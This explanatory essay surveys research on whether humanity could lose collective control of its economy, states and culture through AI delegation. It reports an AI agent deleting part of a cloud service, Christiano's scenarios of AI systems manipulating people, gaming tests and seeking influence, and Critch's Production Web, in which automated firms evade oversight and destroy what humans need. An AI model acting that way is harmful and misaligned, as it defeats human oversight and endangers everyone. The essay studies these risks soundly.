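# Can humanity as a whole lose control of its collective systems?

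## What it means for a person, a group or humanity to be in control

Collective control is the ability of a group of people, or of humanity as a whole, to set and change shared goals and reliably achieve them. Individual control is one person's ability to set and change goals for their own life and reliably achieve them. Humanity's collective systems are the large systems, mainly the economy, states and culture, that shape everyone's future and that no one person runs. Companies and governments are handing more and more decisions inside these systems to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about whether humanity could lose control of the systems as a result, even if no AI ever tried to take over.

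Much of the disagreement about whether humanity can lose control of its collective systems comes from different meanings of "control", a term that most of the literature on losing control of AI never defines. Some writers doubt that humanity ever had control of these systems. Others expect competition between firms and between states to lead to outcomes no one wanted, or expect institutions to stop serving people once those institutions no longer depend on people's work and taxes. More optimistic writers think that many owners, voters and governments will keep one another in check. Still others see the main danger in AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or in a few people who rule with AI's help.

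### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. The definition excludes impossible goals, such as traveling faster than light, and desired results that come by luck, such as winning the lottery. It also excludes foregone conclusions, such as the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

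Chin and colleagues set no fixed threshold for "plausibly" or "reliably", because both depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. For example, a moon landing was out of reach for nearly all of history but quite plausible by the mid-twentieth century. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody has complete control.

Under this definition, control depends on whether people can get the things they care about. Command over anyone or anything else is at most a means to that, so the definition does not require it. A shepherd with a good dog, for example, decides where the flock goes without directing each sheep. Command can also be insufficient, since a farmer who has a large harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

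Chin and colleagues then give four requirements for being in control. The most basic is the ability to set goals and replace them when they fail. A job seeker whose application fails sends out others, and after a long search may switch to a different goal, such as early retirement. One who applies only for jobs far beyond their qualifications may end up destitute and then struggle to set even modest goals.

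Control also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off and measures again. Each step can fail by itself. A thermostat that took one reading a year couldn't keep the room at the set temperature, however good the heater was.

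Control also requires capacity. Chin and colleagues use the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term "requisite variety" for having enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbances arise. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, even with every part working, because it cannot put out enough heat. The capacity also has to be used, since the room will be just as cold if the owner caps a more powerful heater to save fuel.

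Finally, the parts of a larger whole need goals that fit well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery company and its drivers can care about different things, such as market share and learning the guitar, as long as the parcels arrive on time. If a driver steals the load, the company has lost control of its delivery, even though the driver is still fully in control of their own goals. This fit between goals is called "alignment" in the broad sense, which applies to people and departments as well as machines. An AI system's alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers, its users or humanity want, and those three can want different things.

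Capacity and alignment trade off against each other. If a company dictates every turn of the route, its drivers are predictable but can't adapt when a road closes. If it gives them more discretion, they can handle the closure, but they also have more freedom to pursue their own aims. Chin and colleagues see the same trade-off in law, where the state weighs each citizen's freedom against the demands of living together. Stricter oversight of the parts can therefore weaken control over the result.

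The paper also points out that control always belongs to someone and always operates at some level. If the Titanic's crew had lost only four watertight compartments, they could have kept the ship afloat, probably all the way to New York, but they lost five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of the passengers would probably have arrived, though late. A failure at one level causes a failure at the next only if nothing in between contains it. So the claim that "humanity is losing control" is incomplete unless it specifies who is losing control and which goal they are becoming less able to achieve.

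### Why humanity is a different kind of case

Chin and colleagues apply the four requirements at three scales. The individual is the simplest because one person senses, decides and acts, and any conflict between that person's goals is resolved, or left unresolved, within one mind.

A coordinated group consists of individuals or smaller groups that have goals of their own. Firms and governments are clear examples. The category also includes the international system, though its goals are vaguer and its members often dispute them. In a firm, at least, an outsider can check the requirements one by one. The firm has a board that sets targets, accounts that show whether it is meeting them, a budget, and a manager responsible for each department.

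Humanity has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed, so an outsider would not know where to look for control. Chin and colleagues conclude that humanity differs from a coordinated group in kind as well as in size. Its goals emerge from interactions among billions of people and many institutions, through markets, culture and the spread of ideas. It has been able to survive shocks because its many peoples and institutions do things in different ways and tend to fail for unrelated reasons. When states or firms pursue conflicting goals, no higher authority can bring them back into line the way a company can with its drivers.

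Chin and colleagues think a collective such as humanity can be in control to a degree, because their definition allows for goals that nobody wrote down. For example, no one gave mathematics the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but anyone who watches mathematicians at work can infer it. They concede that attributing goals in this way is rather subjective.

An observer who infers humanity's goals from results will conclude that humanity always gets what it wants, including arms races and financial crashes, and "control" then no longer distinguishes anything. The definition stays useful if the observer counts only aims that people stated, or clearly shared, before the result. Some cases pass this stricter test. The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals and Sustainable Development Goals are at least explicit, whatever their results, and Chin and colleagues offer the protection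 of the ozone layer as a control loop of humanity that worked. By this standard, humanity has sometimes exercised collective control over particular problems but has never had anything like general control over its direction.

Scale also affects what a loss of control would look like. A company can lose control in an afternoon, but Chin and colleagues expect humanity's loss to come more often from many local decisions to delegate, each sensible by itself. Other researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

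### When individual and collective control come apart

Individual control and collective control don't always go together. In a large, well-run democracy, one person's vote almost never decides a national election, and that person may live for years under laws they voted against. Yet the country may still set sensible goals, notice when policies fail and change them. Chin and colleagues describe elections as a way for the people to force alignment on the government, since a government that pursues the wrong goals will not stay in power. That pressure comes from millions of voters, and any one of them could stay home without weakening it. That most people have almost no power over their society's course is therefore poor evidence that the society is out of control.

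People may also all be free to choose, make choices that are good by their own standards, and still produce an outcome that none of them wants. This is called a collective action problem. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the term to any situation in which every member of a group would be better off if all did a certain thing than if none did, but conflicting interests threaten to leave everyone worse off than if all had done it. In the version that matters most in the debate over AI, each actor does best by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off when everyone makes it.

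A collective action problem requires conflicting interests. People who understand the situation perfectly still have a reason to make the harmful choice. By contrast, two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals have a coordination problem, which a phone call solves. David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that collective action is harder in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the project will fail if he shirks. A thousand neighbours will struggle to do so, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

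An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Ten firms each decide whether to delegate an important decision to AI. A firm that delegates gains 3, say from lower costs. But each delegation also makes all ten firms lose 1, including the one that delegated, perhaps because fewer people in the industry still learn how to make that decision or spot a bad one.

A firm that delegates gains 3 and loses 1 from its own decision, so it comes out 2 ahead whatever the other nine do. It ends at 2 instead of 0 if none of them delegates, and at −7 instead of −9 if all of them do. Every firm therefore delegates and ends at 3 − 10 = −7, although all ten would have stayed at 0 if none had delegated.

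| Firms that delegate | Each delegating firm ends at | Each abstaining firm ends at | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −21 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 | −42 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 | −63 |
| 10 | −7 | none | −70 |

Firms that delegate are better off than before when only one or two do so. They become worse off than before only when a fourth joins, and by then firms that hold back are even worse off. A firm that judged delegation by the results of the early adopters would wrongly conclude that firms benefit when everybody delegates.

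The same problem arises across a range of numbers. Suppose there are ten firms, and each firm that delegates does 1 unit of damage to every firm, itself included. If the private gain from delegating is between 1 and 10, each firm benefits by delegating, but all of them are worse off if they all do it. Below that range, even the firm that delegates loses by it, and above it, everyone is better off when all the firms delegate.

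In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) worked out the general form of such cases. He starts from professional ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. One player told Newsweek, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Schelling then asks how large a group has to be before its members gain by holding back together, even if nobody outside the group does. In the example of the ten firms, the answer is four. If three firms abstain, each ends at −7, the same as if everyone had delegated. If four abstain, each ends at −6. The six firms outside the agreement do better still, at −3 each, and a member that leaves while the others stay gains 2. A group can therefore benefit from holding back on its own, though the firms outside it benefit more.

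Each of the ten owners in this story still controls their AI system. Each system does what its owner wants, and each owner would make the same choice again. Even perfect alignment between an AI and its user does not prevent the −7.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured such a trap among American college students who use TikTok. They first asked how much money each student would need to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. The average was $55, and 92% of users wanted at least some payment, which by the usual standards of economics makes TikTok valuable to them. The researchers then offered a different choice, in which all participating students at the university, including the respondent, would deactivate their accounts together. 60% of the active users were willing to pay for this, and the average student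 would have paid $24. When asked why they still used the app, students most often gave reasons that amounted to fear of missing out.

The pattern was weaker for Instagram. Students wanted $47 to leave Instagram on their own, and 46% would pay for everyone to leave. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation and map apps, where not using the app while others do should hurt much less. Students clearly valued the existence of those apps, so the TikTok result does not appear to be an artefact of the method or a general dislike of apps. The sample is limited, though, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and they may well be more tired of the app than those who declined. The study shows that a popular product can be a trap for a good share of its users, but not how many products are traps.

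The evidence so far is mixed on whether delegation to AI has this structure. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which it does. At low levels of adoption, delegation saves effort and may even improve the quality of the results. Past a critical threshold, undetected errors spread, people lose the ability to judge what the AI produces, and quality falls, yet each user still has reason to keep delegating. The model offers a plausible cause for the illustrative "damage of 1" but doesn't measure how large the damage is.

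Experiments have found that delegating decisions to an AI can also benefit other people. In the bargaining games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants could let an AI negotiate for them. Their counterparts, who had no AI help, gained slightly more on average than those who delegated (0.218 against 0.201 on the study's measure of individual gain), and the delegators seem to have benefited a little as well. Reluctance to give up the decision kept people from delegating. If each delegation helps others, as it did here, people left to choose freely may delegate too little. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that, in games where a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss, groups succeeded significantly more often when their members picked a ready-made agent to act for them or programmed their own.

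These are small games with a clear common payoff, and the agents could do little to change the world outside them. They are weak evidence about an economy in which most firms have delegated for ten years and few people remember the alternative. But they do show that the trap is not inherent in delegation. Anyone who thinks a given kind of delegation is harmful in aggregate has to identify how it harms others and give some reason to think that this harm is larger than the gain.

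### Control of AI, of outcomes, and of other people

The phrase "loss of control" covers at least three situations, and writers on AI often slide from one to another.

"Losing control" most often refers to an AI system whose operators can no longer constrain what it does. The larger fear is of a system that nobody could stop, but this can also happen on a small scale. Chin and colleagues recount that in December 2025 an AI agent named Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The operators lost control of the agent for a time, and customers lost access to services they relied on until the service came back.

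People lose control of outcomes when they can no longer reliably get what they care about, such as food, fair trials or a decent income. This can happen even if machines do exactly what their users ask. The ten firms are in this position. Courts increasingly are too, because fabricating evidence with AI takes little effort and proving that evidence is genuine takes a lot. Chin and colleagues report the same imbalance in scientific publishing, where low-quality papers written with AI have overwhelmed the people who moderate and review submissions. Judges and editors have less control than they did, although no AI has gained any, so disruption alone can cause people to lose control.

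Finally, some people can lose control to others. When a government uses AI to monitor its critics, it gains control and the public loses it, so in a sense control has only passed from some humans to others. The example of the ten firms leaves out this possibility because the firms that cause the damage also suffer it, whereas often different people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses climate change as an example. It is a collective action problem between nations that persist through time, because all of them end up worse off, but it may not be one between individuals alive today. The old and rich, who do much of the damage, will mostly be gone when the young and poor suffer the consequences. The old and rich therefore have nothing to gain from a mutual agreement to stop, so the argument that restraint is in everyone's interest doesn't apply to them.

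One party can lose control without another gaining it. In 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for an estimated 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one of them could stop work at thousands of firms at once without giving anyone else more control.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of loss may do nothing for another, or make it worse. A reliable off switch would guard against a runaway system, but it would not help the ten firms, because none of them has any reason to press it. And if only a handful of people hold the switch to systems that everyone else depends on, it gives them power over everyone else.

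It also matters how long a loss of control lasts. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It cut back on hiring, found that quality suffered in the harder cases, and started recruiting people again. Klarna had lost control over service quality, but it noticed the loss and reversed it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a much greater loss, in which humanity no longer has meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation or any realistic means of regaining it. They note that this could happen amid material prosperity and without a hostile AI. They also argue that delegation alone does not qualify, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.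 A claim that humanity could lose control permanently therefore has to explain why people could not notice and reverse the loss of control over an economy or a state, as Klarna did with its customer service.

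## The view that humanity never had collective control

Some writers think humanity never controlled its economy, states or culture, so it has no such control to lose. In his essay *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward Lee writes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022), a post about sustainability on the site Do the Math, makes the same point by comparing humanity's path to an amusement park ride that gives children an ornamental steering wheel.

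### Why nobody is steering

The economist Robin Hanson wrote *No One Rules The World* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after giving 79 talks about *The Age of Em*, his book describing a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains. Listeners kept objecting, asking how such a future could happen if most people today would reject it. Hanson thinks they picture social outcomes as a weighted average of what everyone wants. When he asked how people would prevent an outcome they disliked, the most common answer was a revolution.

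Hanson replies that even the present doesn't work like this. Revolutions are rare, many fail, and some succeed without achieving their aims. The world already has many features that most people dislike, and even more that most people don't know what to think about. He suspects that people hold the future to a different standard because they know so little about it. Without details, choices look simpler and practical constraints seem to matter less.

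People therefore only dimly understand their options, and even when they do understand them, they struggle to act together. Joint action takes large organisations, which are often weak, expensive and themselves out of control. Acting locally for local ends is much easier, but the combined result can be something most people dislike. Hanson thinks this is especially true of technology, which has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought.

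When any one laboratory can develop a technology alone, the most eager laboratory in effect decides for everyone, and average opinion counts for little. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 laboratories could each develop some technology, and that each independently has a 2% chance in any given year of wanting it enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead within the year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though on average 98 of the 100 hold back.

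Hanson argues that nobody can reliably stop a technology. Lee doubts that even the people who build a technology decide what it becomes. He compares a programmer who takes full credit for a program to a shopper who drives a bag of groceries home and takes credit for it, forgetting the car, the farms and the economy behind the food. The programmer overlooks the languages, libraries and tools that other people wrote, a mistake Lee calls "digital creationism". He sees engineers as agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. They introduce variations, and users and the surrounding culture do much to determine which ones spread.

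Lee cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, and a very badly made boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may likewise have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. Facebook also changes its users, who then change Facebook, and Lee likens this to steering a car on roads that shift with every turn. He thinks this is why privacy laws have done so little. The laws are meant to change how companies behave, but people give up their privacy even when the small print describes what will happen to their data.

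The boat example is vivid but fits Facebook imperfectly, because the sea has no wants, while the teenagers wanted something from Facebook and to some extent got it. Selection by users is still selection by people, even if none of them sees the whole process.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised this view in the debate about gradual disempowerment in February 2025. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he called the case for gradual disempowerment one of the smarter arguments he had seen, then asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He is not very worried, mainly because he expects competing owners and AI systems to keep one another in check.

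Hanson also starts from the premise that nobody was ever in control, but he is worried. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he treats descendants with greatly changed values as the default, with or without AI. He also thinks the process that used to keep cultures healthy is failing. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, on the blog Nothing Human, quotes his reasoning, which is that humans progress by copying one another's behaviour while natural selection sorts good habits from bad. This works only if there is enough variety and selection pressure relative to how fast the environment and the culture are changing. Otherwise, culture should drift towards habits that harm the people who have them. So accepting that nobody was ever in control does not settle whether people should worry.

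### How farming spread without anyone choosing it

The best historical example for this view is the rise of agriculture, which Guive Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming.

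Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band of foragers that preferred its old way of life could keep it only as long as it could hold its land.

Recent genetic work supports a central part of this story, at least in Europe. Archaeologists long debated whether foragers there learned farming from their neighbours or farmers moved in and replaced them. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025), ancient DNA shifted the debate decisively towards migration from the Aegean and western Anatolia, beginning around 8,600 years ago.

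LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, then estimated how much learning took place. They simulated farmers and foragers who moved, had children, competed for resources and sometimes passed on farming. They compared the results with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans and with archaeological estimates of how fast farming spread. In the simulation that fit best, fewer than 0.1% of farmers converted a forager each year. If European foragers had looked at farming and decided they preferred it, that figure should be much higher.

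Farming spread at about 1 kilometre a year, or 25 kilometres in a generation. At that speed it would take about 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres, so nobody alive at the time could have seen where it was leading, let alone stopped it.

Migration doesn't prove that farmers won by fighting, since a population that grows faster can also crowd out its neighbours. In Anatolia, local foragers took up farming themselves. The harm to health also varied. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a systematic review that found people becoming shorter in 14 separate analyses across several continents, but in some regions height held steady or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) cites a growing body of research in which foragers and farmers differed less in diet, body size and disease than the classic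 account suggests. Assadi's main point holds despite these limits, because a change can spread without anyone choosing it, whether or not it makes people healthier.

Assadi leaves open the possibility that humanity can choose. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world, so their failure to coordinate is weak evidence about people who have such means. He also points to choices that lasted despite competition, such as some political constitutions and many features of the world religions. He thinks any of three things could in principle restrain competition in future: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or defences good enough for communities to ignore their rivals.

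### Good steering at small scales, poor steering at large ones

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) takes a middle position. It describes history as a series of forces, each of which gave rise to the next. Physics produced life, and biological evolution produced humans and their culture. These forces operated without foresight. Early cultures also developed largely without it. People made cheese, for example, long before anyone knew about bacteria.

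Humans are the first partial exception, because they can look ahead and plan. They plan well at small and medium scales, such as constructing a building or running a mass vaccination campaign, but badly at the largest scales, where they mostly don't try. Few people have a plan for what international politics should look like in fifty years. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons and climate change, is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave to their great-great-grandchildren.

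Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D blame three barriers. People don't understand the long-run effects of what they do, they often care more about the near future, and they find it hard to work together. Hanson's argument covers the first and third. The second is a separate problem, because even perfectly informed and well-coordinated people would steer the distant future badly if they cared little about it.

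These barriers are matters of degree. People have some foresight, some concern for the long run and some ability to coordinate. The campaign to abolish slavery and the founding of the United Nations were deliberate attempts to change the world's direction. Some such attempts had significant success, but all had important consequences that nobody expected. The number or skill of their supporters doesn't explain very well which ones worked.

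If all three abilities improved enough, the world could pass through what the essay calls a Choice Transition, in which deliberate, farsighted steering becomes strong enough to govern which new forces arise. Those steering could do this without being all-powerful, as long as they could see a new force coming, such as a destructive kind of competition, and either prevent it or deliberately accept it. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think such a shift is very likely at some point and would probably never be reversed, since those in control could stop any rival from emerging.

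Under this concept, an informed liberal democracy could do the steering, but so could an immortal dictator or an AI system. *The Choice Transition* cites C. S. Lewis, who feared in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that humanity's power over itself would really be one generation's power to decide what all later ones become.

AI could help humanity gain collective control by improving forecasting and making agreements easier to negotiate. It could also intensify competition until firms and states can pursue nothing except efficiency and growth. On this account, humanity has never had general control but might still gain it, and could also lose the chance to do so.

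### The eradication of smallpox

Lee calls it "patently absurd" to imagine that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. The eradication of smallpox is probably the clearest counterexample. The disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to a World Health Organization statement reported in Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020).

*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in a history of the smallpox eradication campaign, describes how the campaign worked. A Soviet delegate proposed global eradication in 1958 at the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states set its policy. The Assembly agreed unanimously the next year but provided no special funds, and most countries did little. In 1966 it voted to fund an intensified programme that would start on 1 January 1967 and finish within ten years. At the time, 31 countries and territories had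 10–15 million cases a year, and probably 1.5–2 million deaths.

The programme had a working control loop. Health workers reported cases, staff decided where to send help, and vaccinators went there. Staff also changed their methods as they learned. In western and central Africa, they found that smallpox spread less easily than most people had thought, and that finding and containing each outbreak quickly was vital. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in that part of the programme were free of the disease. Returning refugees brought smallpox back to Bangladesh in 1972, and the programme stopped transmission there in 1975.

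The last natural case of smallpox came ten years, nine months and 26 days after the start. The patient was Ali Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia. Origins, a history publication from Ohio State University, reports that he worked part-time as a vaccinator but had not been vaccinated himself. He caught the disease after guiding infected children to an isolation camp in October 1977. On 8 May 1980, after independent commissions had checked the evidence, the Assembly declared the world free of smallpox.

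| Smallpox and the campaign against it | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of the disease to all countries in 1967 | more than 1,350 |
| International spending on the campaign, 1967–1979 | 98 |
| Spending by the affected countries, 1967–1979 | about 200 |

The whole campaign cost less than a quarter of what smallpox cost the world in a single year. Even so, the Assembly accepted its first budget of $2.4 million by "the narrowest of margins", and most countries struggled to sustain interest for more than five or six years. In several, the campaign barely succeeded, sometimes because of lucky political events.

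Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, one attack gave lifelong immunity in nearly all cases, and the vaccine was cheap and survived heat. An earlier attempt to eradicate malaria had failed. No country gained an advantage over its rivals by keeping smallpox, whereas a firm or an army may well gain one by delegating decisions to AI. The campaign shows that humanity can set a shared goal and reach it, but it is much weaker evidence that humanity can hold back something that gives its users an advantage.

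### What people can lose without ever having been in charge

The argument that humanity has no control to lose works only if control is all or nothing. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree and think humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals. That seems generous given how farming spread. But the argument requires that humanity have no control at all, and the eradication of smallpox shows that it has some.

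Lee concedes that people can nudge technology and culture with incentives and penalties, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But this partial control could shrink, and in thirty years the same nudges might no longer work. Such a loss may matter most when people have little control to begin with. The smallpox campaign had so little to spare that even a modest loss of money, attention or trust between governments might have made it fail.

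The other weakness is that people can benefit from a system without steering it. A village that depends on a river suffers if the river changes course, even though the village never controlled it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Cowen along these lines in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He agrees that no single body was ever in charge, but argues that human preferences and decisions, unequally weighted, have still been the main influence on outcomes, because anyone who wanted power needed other people's cooperation. When systems failed people badly enough, the systems broke down, and people eventually changed or replaced them. If AI makes that cooperation unnecessary, the systems could stop serving people even though nobody had ever steered them.

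Cowen's doubts about whether AI would have that effect need a separate answer, and his rhetorical question doesn't provide one. If people were never in control, their past good fortune came from conditions that they did not arrange and may not be able to restore.

The view does correct how people talk about the risk. "Losing control" suggests that someone once had control and that the task is to keep it. More accurately, people could lose a limited ability to steer, the benefits of systems that nobody steers, or the chance to steer better later. Describing these dangers differently doesn't remove them. Hanson's own argument implies that they are harder to avoid, because if coordination is as difficult as he says, people who dislike where AI is taking them will also find it difficult to stop.

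## The view that competition can take everyone where no one wants to go

Some writers think that if nobody steers the economy, states or culture, competition mostly determines where they go. Firms and states that adopt an advantageous practice tend to displace those that don't, whatever any of them would prefer. On this view, a whole economy could fall into the same trap as the ten firms once AI can do most of the work.

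The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main idea in a 2014 book. Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano in 2019 and Andrew Critch in 2021, turned it into stories about companies and governments, though they disagree about what goes wrong in those stories.

### Selection in a world of many powers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is mostly about a single AI system taking over the world, but Chapter 11 covers multipolar scenarios, in which many powerful actors, human or AI, coexist and none can dictate to the rest. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom considers a world where cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and the law protects property well. Wages then fall to roughly the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a person needs to live on. All income goes to capital, which includes the AI systems. People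 who own some capital become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

*Superintelligence 18* summarises a later part of the chapter, about a more distant future in which the artificial minds that earn the most may not be conscious or have any experiences worth having. If they replaced people, Earth could have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

Bostrom (2004) had described the mechanism ten years earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In the paper's scenario, people have copied their minds onto computers and can rent mental skills from specialist companies. Some rent arithmetic, then language, and finally the ability to make decisions about their own lives. Others prefer to do their own thinking, but they get less done, so over time they lose out to those who rent.

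They could lose out in two ways. They might die out for lack of resources, as a species does when a rival takes its food. Or they might survive, perhaps in the same numbers, while controlling an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because their rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

One country can't solve this by protecting its own hobbyists. If it taxes outsourcing and subsidises people who think for themselves, it becomes less productive than countries that don't, and they grow faster. It may foresee this and drop the policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could control the process. He says he doesn't know whether competition will lead to such a bleak outcome.

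Later writers kept Bostrom's argument about selection but applied it to ordinary companies. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its employees with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change increases profits. The company still serves human customers and perhaps some human shareholders, but Alexander then removes them too. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials from place to place. Critch credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard human values.

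### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that an AI catastrophe would probably be slower and less dramatic than a surprise attack by a malicious machine. He assumes researchers have failed to solve "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants.

His first scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works, but it can't learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, trial and error works better for reducing reported crime than for preventing crime, and better for increasing someone's wealth on paper than for increasing their control over resources.

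At first, pursuing the measurable goal also serves the real one. Companies make profits by giving customers what they want, for example, and the police reduce complaints by doing their job. As the systems get better at their tasks, they find other ways to meet the measurable goal. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police suppress complaints. Investors try to change the world with their money, and their advisers persuade them that they are succeeding.

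People can correct a bad measure as long as they understand what is going wrong. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for them, so they delegate those as well, to systems that pursue another measurable goal. Competition makes it hard to stop, because a state that slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

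The second scenario in *What failure looks like* involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such systems would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good behaviour would favour the systems that are best at seeming well behaved. Many automated systems might eventually fail together during a war or cyberattack, when people could no longer recover without them.

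This second scenario is closer to the AI takeover that people fear. The later debate about gradual disempowerment draws more on the first, in which people keep their titles, shares and votes, but these give them less and less influence. But Christiano presents both as what happens if alignment fails, so neither shows that competition alone would produce the same result.

### An outcome that doesn't depend on who does what

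In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) shifts attention from individual machines to the conditions in which they compete. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome no matter which people, companies or machines carry out its steps.

A group walking to a restaurant is a simple example of a robust, agent-agnostic process. It is robust because if one member wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than keeping a single member away from the restaurant. Critch thinks dangerous uses of AI could work similarly. If so, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, and might be harder than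 changing the incentives that all of them face.

Critch suspects that any robust process has a control loop that keeps it going. In an economy, that loop is competitive pressure. Sales and profits show which methods produce more, money flows to the firms that use them, and other firms copy them or shrink. Nobody has to run this loop or want its results. Critch also warns against treating such processes as agents. He doesn't think they are all bad, and supports, for example, a proposal to use market-like competition to develop better ways of regulating AI.

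Changing who does what can test whether an outcome depends on particular agents. Critch does this with an imaginary war between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically against any attack they detect. In the other, people monitor the systems but have public orders to retaliate. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions, since each country relies on the threat of annihilation to deter the other. But the two versions differ more than they seem to in the story, because a person can disbelieve an alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

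### The Production Web, step by step

Critch's main example is the Production Web, a story about an economy that gradually stops needing people. Several technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's finances, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling some disputes between staff. Firms that don't use it start to fall behind. A board can still refuse to automate, but that no longer protects anyone, because a more automated rival takes the firm's customers.

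The most automated companies can negotiate and complete deals faster than the rest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they eventually need nothing from other companies. Businesses run by people can then no longer put pressure on them by withholding something they need. The economist Anton Korinek also thinks an economy could work without humans, according to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business.

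Next, one company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, so few have an immediate reason to protest. These companies then have no employees who could strike, refuse an order or report what the company is doing.

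Customers see little reason to object either, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry. More exactly, its behaviour depends on a huge network of parameters that its developers trained to reproduce successful business practices and that nobody can interpret.

Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators then lose the payment records that helped them follow what companies were doing, and audits reveal little. The companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts can't help much, because competition cases depend mainly on harm to consumers, who are getting low prices.

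By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humanity dies out.

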